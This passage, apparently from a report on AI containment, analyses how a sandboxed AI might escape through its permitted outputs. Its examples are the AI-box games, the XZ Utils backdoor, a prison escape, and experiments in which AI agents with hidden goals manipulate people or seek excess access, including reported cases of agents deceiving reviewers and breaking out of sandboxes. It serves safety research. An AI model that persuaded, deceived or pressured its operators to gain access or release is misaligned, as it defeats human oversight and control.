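Later work made the theory fit AI containment better without changing this. Reid, in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, describes a 1992 SRI report as the accepted extension of noninterference to intransitive policies. Such a policy could allow an AI to influence its operator, and the operator to influence the network, but forbid the AI to influence the network directly. The laboratory with the water pumps had essentially this arrangement. Its breach complied with the policy because the AI influenced only the operator,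 who connected the cable.

### Two routes and two rates

In an invented example, an operator has run 1,000 similar deployments of an AI agent without a technical escape. If the chance of an escape in each deployment is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the escape rate is no higher than that. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

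Suppose also that breaches through permitted output occur in 5% of deployments. If the two kinds of breach are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.003) × (1 − 0.05), or about 5.3%. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Invented scenario | Escape rate (upper limit) | Output breach rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.3% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Sandbox ten times better | 0.03% | 5% | 5.0% |
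| Perfect sandbox | 0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Output breaches halved | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The 5% is arbitrary. If the real figure were 0.01%, the sandbox could account for nearly all of the risk, and improving it would be the right priority. The operator can't tell from 1,000 deployments without an escape which of these situations they are in.

The total hardly depends on whether the two kinds of breach are independent. It would be 5.0% if every escape happened in a deployment that also had an output breach, and 5.3% if the two never coincided. The assumption that the rate of output breaches stays at 5% when the sandbox improves is more important.

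The rule of three also requires the deployments to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 deployments came from running ten models 100 times each, and any model able to escape would do so every time. The operator would then have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the escape rate would rise from 0.3% to about 26%. Runs can also affect each other directly, as they did in AISI's tests.

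Finally, a security record is informative only if the operator can notice the breaches it is meant to count. An escape that leaves code running on the host is detectable in principle, but a password hidden in a well-written summary may leave no sign. So 1,000 deployments with no known output breach are reassuring only if somebody was looking for one.

### Is the record irrelevant, then?

A sandbox's security record is some evidence about breaches through permitted output, because isolation affects how easily operators can prevent them. Isolation doesn't prevent these breaches by itself.

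A sound sandbox forces everything the AI sends out through a few known channels, where the operator can watch it. Suppose, in the invented example, that a monitor stops 80% of the harmful output it inspects. The output breach rate then falls from 5% to 1%. But if a hole in the sandbox lets half of the harmful messages bypass the monitor, the monitor stops only 40% of them, and the rate is 3%. Repairing the hole would cut that rate by two thirds, to 1%. The calculation in the table does not include this benefit because it held the output rate fixed.

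This is the best argument for taking the record seriously, and AISI's experience partly supports it. The institute detected the agents' activity by monitoring outgoing traffic, but only because the agents used Tor, not because of their deceptive messages. A good escape record is evidence that a monitor will see everything the AI sends, but it has no bearing on whether the monitor will recognise a harmful message.

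Isolation also limits what the AI knows, and an AI can't leak a file it has never seen. If the firm in the earlier example had removed the administrator's password from the server logs, the model could not have hidden it in the summary. A sandbox's record of keeping programs away from each other's files is therefore relevant to leaks, but it is less relevant to persuasion. Without internet access, AISI's agent could not have researched a software maintainer, but an AI could still write a false report about a water pump using the information the operators supplied for the job and whatever it learned in training.

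### The record of insiders and data loss

Security researchers keep records of people who misuse their legitimate access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) uses data from almost a hundred contributors to analyse more than 22,000 confirmed breaches over about a year ending in late 2025. Verizon counts a breach when data has definitely reached an unauthorised party, even if no one broke a technical barrier.

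Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) classifies 3% of these breaches (more than 600) as privilege misuse and 8% (more than 1,700) as miscellaneous errors. It attributes 12% of cases, including accidents, to people inside the organisation. Their share ranged from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education.

Data-loss prevention software provides another kind of record by flagging material employees send out that breaks company rules. Verizon's sample contains 858,440 such events involving generative AI tools, and the most common material was source code. Using unapproved AI services is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in these data. The leaks come from employees, not AI systems, but they otherwise resemble breaches through permitted output. The employees had legitimate access to the code and a working web connection, so they had no barrier to bypass.

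These records do count misuse of authorised access, but they can't supply the missing number in the invented example, because Verizon reports each category's share of known breaches, not the chance that a given employee will cause one. A share can also fall because another category grows. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, errors dropped from 25% to 8% of breaches while break-ins that Verizon calls system intrusions rose from 36% to 61%, so the drop in errors doesn't necessarily mean that employees became more careful.

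The definitions don't match exactly either. An agent that deletes live customer records has disclosed nothing, so Verizon would record an incident but not a breach. Even if someone measured the rate for human employees, it is unclear how far it would apply to AI agents. An employee who leaks documents may lose their job or go to prison, whereas an agent may have no comparable reason to hold back. On the other hand, an operator can record every message an agent sends, which few employees would tolerate.

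### Why attackers left this route alone

Decades of attacks on sandboxes produced little trouble through permitted output, but that record offers little reassurance about a contained AI because the attackers were people outside the sandbox who used the confined program as a tool. A criminal who rents a virtual machine to attack other customers on the same host can already phone or email people. They need the program to escape so that they can reach the other customers' data, and would gain nothing by having it print a persuasive message.

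Gligor had a similar reason for ignoring channels that only administrators could exploit, but it doesn't apply to a contained AI. If the AI is trying to affect the outside world and can't break out of the sandbox, its permitted outputs are its best and perhaps only way to do so. Insiders are a closer comparison than malware authors, but an insider can also photograph a screen or meet somebody after work, which a contained AI can't do.

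Older programs also could not exploit their outputs in this way. A program in a 1990s virtual machine could not have answered an administrator's questions or changed its story when challenged. Such cases are therefore missing from the historical record for two reasons, neither of which implies that the route is hard to use.

When human attackers did need to get past people, they relied heavily on permitted channels. Companies open email and telephone lines on purpose, and attackers use them because they are effective. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal credentials or open malicious files, was involved in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Pretexting, which uses an invented story to build trust, was involved in a further 6%.

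Two of the 2026 incidents suggest that AI agents also take whichever route is easier. AISI's agents, which had open internet access, did not attack their sandbox, whereas OpenAI's model in the NanoGPT contest, which was restricted to Slack, broke out. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is weak evidence. But if the pattern is real, restricting an agent's outputs gives it more reason to attack the sandbox, and strengthening the sandbox may lead to more attempts through the outputs. In that case, the absence of escapes by agents with open internet access would be a poor guide to how well the same sandbox would hold an agent with only a text channel.

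## What did the AI-box games show?

An AI that has only a text channel and can't break out of its sandbox needs somebody to let it out. In the AI-box games, which began in 2002, one person plays such an AI and another plays the gatekeeper who can release it. Several people playing the AI have won just by typing for a few hours. Their wins are evidence that someone who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded, but an operator can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

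### The argument behind the game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the game after having the same argument many times. People would propose building an AI on sealed hardware, with one line of communication to its programmers, and releasing it only once they were convinced it was safe. He would reply that an AI far more intelligent than a human would simply persuade them to release it. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that people usually answered that they could not imagine anything even such an AI could say to change their minds, and that they could always just say no.

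Argument alone can't settle whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. If a human could persuade a determined gatekeeper, a much more intelligent AI presumably could too. Yudkowsky later wrote that people who can't think of an argument that would convince them have only failed to find one so far. That is true, but it doesn't show that such an argument exists.

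After the first two games, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for repeating them. The players exchange text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The player in the AI's role may lie and promise anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release it. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

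### Wins and losses

Yudkowsky played the AI in his first two games, against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and both let him out. Russell would have received $10 for keeping the AI in, and McFadzean $20. McFadzean knew about the first game but did not think it proved anything about him.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he says that he played three of these games after checking that the players could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. His overall record is three wins in five games. He has not published his arguments, and says only that he used no bribe or special trick and "did it the hard way".

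Other people's results are mixed. In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Garret (2008), an amateur magician, describes losing as the AI. He treated the game as improvised drama, giving his AI a name, a personality and a long history, and tried to make the gatekeeper care about her. He came away convinced that a superhuman AI would have no trouble escaping, although his own failure to escape does little to support that.

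In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the player Tuxedage reports that he lost his first game as the AI and won a later one against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. (The other win in the title was as gatekeeper.) He then lost his next two games. He had changed the rules in the AI's favour by banning gatekeepers from doing other things during the game or typing "k" after every message without considering it. Even so, he thought that gatekeepers should normally win.

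Asked after the game whether he stood by his decision to let the AI out, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He said he had gone through a phase of wanting to let it out. Such a phase is harmless in a game, but an operator who has connected a real system to the internet may not be able to undo it a week later.

Two other accounts describe games that the AI lost. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper found the game too dull to summarize. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, the AI player's plan depended on the gatekeeper believing that a special computer program existed for the game. The player pretended beforehand to be writing one, but the bluff failed.

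*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which Datawitch, the gatekeeper, lost to a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had at first dismissed the idea of playing because losing seemed impossible. They played for about four hours, typing in separate rooms, with no money at stake.

### The win with a published log

In 2015 a player called pinkgothic won a game and, with the gatekeeper's consent, published most of the conversation. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is the only detailed account of a win among these reports. The winner had expected to lose, claimed no talent for argument and had taken up the game as a variation on their hobby of role-playing by text.

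The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner. Before the game he put his chance of losing at 0%, because he meant to keep the AI in "by any means". He planned to run down the clock by keeping the AI busy with questions, and this worked for about two hours.

Then pinkgothic managed to turn the conversation to the AI's confinement, arguing that keeping a thinking being in something like sensory deprivation was cruel and would gradually damage its ability to think. The operators could avoid the damage by restarting the AI from a backup, but then the AI could not know whether they had already done so, perhaps many times. It begged the gatekeeper to say that this was its first run. Tarwedge asked a few more questions and released it. As pinkgothic understood his later explanation, he had either run out of reasons to refuse or lost track of them.

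The AI appealed to the gatekeeper's pity and wish not to be the kind of person who would do this to somebody. It had not done anything for the gatekeeper or proved that it was safe. pinkgothic doubted that the appeal would work on everyone, particularly on people who judge actions purely by their consequences.

Part of the log is reconstructed from memory because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game. A third person who reviewed the game accepted it as a win, but thought the scenario the players had agreed on, in which Tarwedge headed the project and his engineers were competent, might have made him a little too trusting.

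Tarwedge also released the AI two minutes after the deadline, because he hadn't looked at the clock. The players had agreed on two and a half hours, and pinkgothic had said at the start that the AI would lose if it was still confined at 19:18. The win probably stands, since they were using Tuxedage's rules, which let a game continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. But the late release makes the result look more fragile than the title suggests.

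### What one success can support

Yudkowsky wanted to refute the claim that no message could persuade somebody who had resolved not to be persuaded, and one genuine counterexample is enough to do that. The day after announcing the protocol, he explained on the mailing list that the games were meant to show people who believed this "that they are wrong".

A game counts as a counterexample only if the gatekeeper was really determined to keep the AI contained. Finney (2002), replying on the same list, was impressed by the games but wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been and what they thought would happen if they gave in. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before each game to show how firm the commitment was. The later reports partly meet this request, since Tarwedge gave his estimate of 0% before he played.

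The games don't establish how often an AI would persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky won three of five games. Even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample of people who might guard an AI, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Selective reporting adds to the uncertainty. A commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without writing about it, and suspected that others had done the same because the result seemed too predictable to report. Suppose the AI wins four of 200 games, or 2%. If people report every AI win but only one gatekeeper win in ten, the public record will contain four AI wins and about 20 losses. That is a success rate of 17%, more than eight times the real one.

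Two other commenters offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they would win as gatekeepers. An AI player would break even by winning one game in 11. The offers show how confident both commenters were, but Datawitch had been just as confident.

An operator needs to know the AI's success rate per conversation because real gatekeepers face many conversations. If an AI had a 1% chance of success in each of 100 independent conversations, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance in each were one in a million, the overall chance would be about one in 10,000. The games are consistent with either success rate per conversation for the staff of a real laboratory.

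### Are the games good evidence even for that?

The most common complaint about the games is their secrecy. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts private so that readers could not pick out the winning argument and decide that it would never have worked on them. Some readers of pinkgothic's log did react that way. But the secrecy also means that outsiders have to take the players' word for what happened. Garret pointed out that an AI player could send the gatekeeper $500 and promise another $500 for announcing a release. A gatekeeper might also give in to publicize the dangers of AI.

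Yudkowsky replied to a related complaint about cheating that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether anyone broke the rules, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. That protects an honest gatekeeper but doesn't prevent collusion. A commenter on Datawitch's post gave a better answer, proposing that a trusted third party read each log and report only whether there had been a bribe or a wish for publicity. Something similar happened after Tuxedage's win, when a reader of the log confirmed that the game had followed the rules. Along with pinkgothic's published log, this makes it hard to dismiss every win as a hoax, though it doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's own wins.

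The players were also self-selected. They came mostly from a small community that took superintelligent AI seriously and enjoyed following strange arguments to their conclusions. One commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether such people were too willing to take arguments seriously, a weakness less common in the general public. Because of this self-selection, the games can't show how often people in general would release the AI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some people can be persuaded to release an AI, especially since AI laboratories may well recruit from the same sort of people.

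The low stakes are a harder objection to dismiss. Every gatekeeper knew that typing the words of release would not free a real AI. Yudkowsky won both of the games played for $10 or $20 and only one of the three played for much larger sums, as one would expect if gatekeepers resist harder when they have more to lose. But five games are too few to tell. If the stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random over five games would include both of the small-stakes games 30% of the time.

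Datawitch accepted that the stakes were unrealistic but argued that the gatekeeper's task was also unrealistically easy. A game lasts a few hours and the opponent is only human, whereas guarding a real AI could be a full-time job. An offer to cure cancer is also worthless in the game, because both players know that the person typing can't do it. A real AI might have a record of useful work, which could give its operators strong reasons to want it released.

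On the other hand, the rules deprive gatekeepers of the best defence that real ones have, which is to stop talking. A commenter on one of the lost games said that with a real AI, he would think its proposal over for a night and ask some other smart people. pinkgothic made the same point about Tarwedge, who in real life would have had time to step away and consult somebody. But AISI's agent answered Demir's warning by inventing a second reviewer, so consulting others helps only if they are who they claim to be.

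Having a human play the AI could also make the games understate or overstate what a real AI could do. The games support Yudkowsky's argument because a system more persuasive than any human should do at least as well as a human did. But that argument assumes the system is skilled at persuasion, and a system could be superhuman at mathematics without being persuasive. The human players also had advantages that a new AI might lack. Ra lived with Datawitch, and pinkgothic had spent years role-playing with Tarwedge. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers never to play against friends, because friends know which arguments will hurt.

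Finally, the rules exclude most of the ways this kind of breach would happen in practice. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the AI doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it. It also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or grants "input-only" internet access that can in fact send requests to any web server. A real AI could escape by either of the last two routes. Yudkowsky excluded them because he was testing whether people could be made to want to release the AI.

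As a result, the game measures one of the hardest ways to get past a person. The Meta employee who acted on a wrong answer never decided to release anything, and AISI's agent aimed to have the maintainer accept a bug fix without noticing the malware. Both would count as losses for the AI under these rules. Even if we knew that determined gatekeepers almost never give in, we would still not know how often operators could be deceived into doing something that looked routine.

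### What became of the game

Researchers writing about containment needed only the claim that a gatekeeper can be persuaded, because a designer can list social engineering as a threat without knowing how common it is. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warned in 2016 that an AI might convince its developers or operators to do dangerous things, and they included social engineering in a list of threats in 2017.

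Nobody appears to have published a trial of the game with a language model as the AI and humans as gatekeepers, though researchers have measured AI persuasion on other tasks. A proper trial would be fairly easy to design and could fix much of what is wrong with the existing record. Researchers could recruit gatekeepers at random, interview them beforehand as Finney suggested, pay them well for refusing to let the AI out, and publish every result. Gatekeepers would still know that it was a game and that nothing was going to escape.

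Developers have also moved away from the game's setup of a sealed AI and a single decision to release it. Datawitch noted that companies gave their chatbots internet access within months of launching them. A commenter replied that people still decide whether each new model is safe enough to release, and that the staff who decide may overestimate how hard they are to fool.

### Could a simulated world do without a gatekeeper?

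In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement, in which an AI would live entirely inside a simulated world. If no information passed between that world and ours, the AI would have nobody to persuade. But Chalmers called such a leakproof world pointless because an AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them somehow. They must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation.

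Chalmers still saw value in simulated worlds as a precaution, mainly because they let people control what information goes in. An AI that has never encountered human beings would know little that could help it manipulate them. Language models, however, learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone puts them in a sandbox.

Garret took the point about observation further in the comments on his post, arguing that anyone who reads what the AI writes is already inside the box and has effectively released the AI unless they then isolate themselves from the rest of the world. This goes too far for most purposes. If a laboratory asks for a cure for cancer and gets a correct one, the answer has left the box but has done nothing the operators meant to prevent. The operators still have to tell that answer from a harmful one. They can make this easier by accepting only very restricted answers,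 such as yes or no, but they will then learn little from the AI.

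## What does the history of social engineering show?

Outside games, people have repeatedly got past working security by winning over someone who controlled it. The people they won over seldom saw themselves as gatekeepers deciding whether to release anything. One was a tired volunteer glad of help, and another was a prison employee who had grown close to two inmates. A contained AI could use some of the same methods, but others depend on false identities, long periods of time or outside helpers, which operators can often deny it.

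### XZ Utils, 2021–2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with others' help in the 2000s, still maintained the project as an unpaid hobby in 2021. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses the project's public emails and code history to reconstruct how an attacker using the name Jia Tan gained control of its releases.

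Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and more followed. Collin had accepted four of them by 22 April 2022, when somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that another of Tan's changes was still waiting. A month later, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that his resources were too limited, that something had to change, and that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

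The emails then became harsher. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Two weeks later, Ens used this answer against him. Ens expressed sympathy about his health but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. The next day, Kumar asked why Tan could not add the change directly. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

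Kumar and Ens were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The deception needed few resources. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, lists the accounts behind all three identities as a GitHub account, three free email accounts with similar names and a couple of others.

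By the end of 2022, 14 months after the first contribution, Tan could change the project's code directly and, as The Intercept (2024) explains, no longer needed anyone's approval. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and arranged for Google's automated bug-finding service to send its reports to Tan. That June, another otherwise unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, offered a speed improvement that the attack later depended on. Collin himself reworked part of it before it went in.

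In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in files used to test the software. The backdoor was code that would let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. Reviewers could not easily read these files, but that was normal because many of the test files had no ordinary source code. The next day, Tan published a release with a script that built the backdoor into the program.

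Tukaani (2024), Collin's website for his projects, confirms that Tan created and signed both affected releases. A check that the software came from an authorised maintainer would therefore have passed. Collin had kept sole access to his main website, but Tan had moved the XZ Utils page to GitHub a month before the attack.

Andres Freund, a programmer who described himself as "not a security researcher", discovered the backdoor because remote logins on his test system had become slow. The message in which he made the attack public, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), shows a refused login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. An error-checking tool had also flagged the hidden code. Tan had responded with a decoy fix, then replaced the malicious files, claiming the new ones would be easier to reproduce. By then Jansen had returned to ask Debian, a major version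 of Linux, to adopt the latest release, and more unknown accounts had supported the request. Debian adopted the release the day before Freund warned it. Most of the systems that had received the backdoor were still pre-release versions.

Cox believes the pressure on Collin worked, but it may only have sped up the decision, because Collin had suggested a bigger role for Tan before the harshest emails arrived. An overworked maintainer had good reason to share control with a productive volunteer even without complaints from strangers. If Collin trusted Tan mainly for doing useful work, the method is more relevant to AI, because a contained system can do useful work without accomplices.

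### The Clinton escape, 2015

At Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, the manipulators were prisoners. Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted of murder, escaped on 6 June 2015 with help from Joyce Mitchell, a prison employee. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report a year later. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, the report drew on more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat and Mitchell.

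Mitchell was a civilian who ran one of the prison's tailor shops. BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster, reports that she had a romantic relationship with the prisoners, smuggled in tools and promised to drive the getaway car. She hid hacksaw blades in frozen hamburger meat, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*. WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) says guards did not routinely search employees' belongings, though they were supposed to. The prison had also housed both men in its honor dorm, a block for inmates with good records.

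The prisoners used the tools to cut through the back walls of their cells. Sweat left his cell on 85 nights to work on the route out. According to the broadcaster WTSP, the Inspector General found that guards should have made more than 400 checks on those nights, and that any one of them, "if conducted properly", would have revealed his absence. The two men came out of a manhole near the prison. During a manhunt of about three weeks, police killed Matt and shot and recaptured Sweat.

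The prisoners relied on manipulation but also broke through physical barriers. Without Mitchell's help, they would have had to get their blades some other way. The Associated Press also lists staff complacency, careless night counts and inadequate cell searches among the causes the Inspector General identified. The closest equivalent for AI would be an operator who gives a model a password that it then uses to break out of its sandbox.

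The 400 failed checks show that a safeguard can exist only on paper. If each check had independently had even a 1% chance of catching Sweat, the chance of catching him at least once would have been about 98%. The checks all failed because the guards had stopped doing them properly.

### How often are people the way in?

Two successful deceptions can't show how often such attempts work, and neither can the wins in the AI-box games. Company security data covers far more cases, but most of it counts breaches rather than attempts.

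People played some part in 62% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 60% a year earlier. That category includes much more than persuasion. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces Verizon's 2025 breakdown, in which misuse of login credentials accounted for 32%, social engineering for 23%, errors for 14% and interaction with malware for 7%. Some breaches fall into more than one group. Software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% in the 2026 data, about twice the share for phishing.

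Help-desk fraud is a simple form of social engineering. A caller might claim to be an employee who has lost their phone just before an important meeting and ask for a new password. The worker who answers can reset passwords and is paid to be helpful, so the attacker needs only a plausible identity and a few minutes. Attackers also pose as the help desk and call employees. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on IBM's study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Social engineering such as impersonating help-desk staff featured in 13% of the attacks, and phishing by voice or text message in 17%.

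Simulated attacks come closer to measuring how people respond to an individual attempt. Companies send their own employees harmless phishing messages and record who falls for them. In Verizon's latest data, the median success rate was 40% higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. This is a relative difference, so if 5% of people fell for the emails, 7% would fall for the calls and texts. The comparison is based on only 35 campaigns that did not use email.

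Some employees report the message. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) gives a reporting rate of 20% in simulated exercises. If 20 people received the same message and each independently had a 20% chance of reporting it, the company would get at least one warning 99% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of clicking, at least one person would click 64% of the time. The outcome would often depend on whether the security team could act on a warning before a click did damage.

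None of these figures compares trained employees with untrained ones, so they don't show how much training helps. Clinton is one discouraging example of a problem recurring after a scandal. BTPM reports that the Inspector General investigated the prison again because of an improper relationship between an inmate and another civilian employee in 2017, two years after the escape.

### What the methods require

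The attackers in these cases used a few methods, often in combination. They claimed authority or expertise, gave the target a reason to hurry, or made it seem that others agreed. They also increased their requests gradually, exploited the target's willingness to help, or did useful work themselves. Matt and Sweat relied on personal attachment. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Example | False identity? | Long period of time? | Accomplices? |
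|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A caller claims to be an employee | Yes, unless the authority rests on real expertise | No | No |
| Urgency | The caller needs a password before a meeting | No | No | No |
| Apparent consensus | Kumar and Ens both demand a new maintainer | Yes, if one person plays several | No | Yes, or several accounts |
| Gradual commitment | Tan moves from small patches to publishing releases | No | Yes | No |
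| Helpfulness | Tan does useful work for an overloaded maintainer | No | Usually, to build up trust | No |
| Personal attachment | Mitchell smuggles tools for prisoners she is close to | No | Yes | No |

Tan used a false name, but a contributor using their real name could also have earned Collin's trust through gradual commitment and useful work. They would have faced more risk once the backdoor was discovered.

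### What carries over to an AI

An operator who knows they are talking to an AI will not mistake it for a colleague who has lost their phone. The AI would also struggle to invent a crowd of supporters if it had only one text channel, although AISI's agent invented a second reviewer once it had internet access. Operators might create a false consensus themselves by asking another copy of the same model to check the AI's work. If both copies share a flaw or goal, the second opinion adds little.

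People can still be manipulated when they know who is asking. Mitchell knew that Matt and Sweat were murderers in a maximum-security prison, and she helped them anyway. An AI can likewise point to a deadline, offer useful work or appeal to sympathy without pretending to be human.

Laboratories can choose who talks to an AI and what it learns about them. Babcock and colleagues recommend preventing an AI from communicating with untrained staff and identifying the information it could use for social engineering. Collin's email about his health contained such information, and Ens exploited it within two weeks. Babcock and colleagues also suggest that intrusion alarms might need to censor the details of what happened. An alarm that quotes an AI's message delivers that message to whoever reads the alarm, though censoring it withholds details that responders need. These precautions are practical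 for a small test team but much less so for a commercial agent that writes to customers all day.

Operators can also reset an AI to an earlier state, which a prison can't do with an inmate. A reset would stop a model from using something an operator told it two weeks earlier, unless the model had kept notes or the operator gave it the old conversation. But the operator would still remember the model's past work. Collin came to trust Tan after months of good work, and a model that has given reliable answers for a year would have a similar reputation, which would carry over to every new copy.

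The AI's main advantage over a human attacker is the number of attempts it can make. Whoever played Tan spent more than two years on one project, while an AI can hold thousands of fluent conversations at once. However, each attempt gives somebody a chance to notice, as in the phishing exercises, if the targets can warn one another. An operator working alone with an AI has no colleague who received the same message. Keeping every transcript and reviewing them together would restore some of this protection. Operators could also shut down every copy of the model after one serious attempt, whereas a human attacker can return under a new name.

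The backdoor could be found without recognizing Tan's deception. Freund noticed a half-second delay, which no argument from Tan could have removed. Similarly, a guard who searched Mitchell's food could have found the blades without knowing about her relationship with the prisoners. For an AI, comparable checks would examine what its code does when it runs, or require a second person to approve a network connection. That person should examine the evidence without relying on the AI's explanation or on the first operator's confidence in it.

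## Can AI systems now persuade or deceive their operators?

In experiments, AI systems have talked people into bad decisions, and in text conversations they have persuaded people better than skilled humans did. But the participants were mostly paid volunteers with little to lose, and researchers had usually told the AI to persuade them. The results are therefore better evidence of what an AI could do to an operator than of how often it would try or how often a trained operator would give in.

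### A coding agent that asks for too much

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an operator's decision. Each of 120 people recruited online made four decisions while talking to an AI: whom to hire, which strategy to pitch to a board, where to invest, and what access to give a coding agent. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests.

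In the access scenario, the person wanted help with a simple website. The agent's hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the home directory, where a computer keeps a user's personal files. It worked towards this by making a series of small yes-or-no requests, much as Jia Tan moved from minor patches to publishing releases of XZ Utils.

Across the four scenarios, people's decisions matched the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. The AI did not cause all of those decisions, because some people would have chosen the same way without pressure. For example, the investment scenario offered only three funds, so someone choosing at random would have picked the AI's target fund a third of the time.

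Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything. With a warden, the AI achieved its hidden goal only 30.4% of the time, even though the warden was weaker than the model it was watching. The warden cut the success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in the access scenario and 38 in the board pitch. The 19-point drop in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. The figures for individual scenarios are rough because each is based on about 30 conversations with a warden and 30 without.

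One warning in the access scenario was that the home directory held all of the user's personal files, which a website project didn't need. The person could check this without judging whether the agent was honest. Participants in the investment scenario could also check the answer, by calculating which fund offered the best expected return. Choosing between two job candidates depends more on judgement, which may be why the warden helped less there, though four scenarios are too few to establish a pattern.

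The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the access scenario, some of the harm was mild, because people who received a false warning usually offered the agent something narrower, such as a single file, and the work could continue. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often classified honest discussion of the candidates as manipulation.

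Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the person being persuaded. In one of the 14 scenarios, a sandboxed AI tried to talk its safety operator into granting unrestricted internet access. Across all the scenarios in the main comparison, the persuader achieved its hidden goal 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Success rates without a warden ranged from under 10% to over 90% depending on the scenario, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The simulated targets were also harder to manipulate than real people and followed the warden's advice much more closely, so these results are weak evidence about how human operators would respond.

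The adversary never saw the warden's messages. An AI that knew a second model was reading the conversation might phrase its requests to satisfy both readers, and this study did not measure how well a warden would handle such requests.

### How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert humans at persuasion, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

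The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54.

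The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. The claims didn't have to be true, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An operator who reads a long, fluent case for granting an AI more access may therefore find it convincing mainly because there is so much of it. Capping the length of an AI's messages would remove some of that advantage, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

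The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

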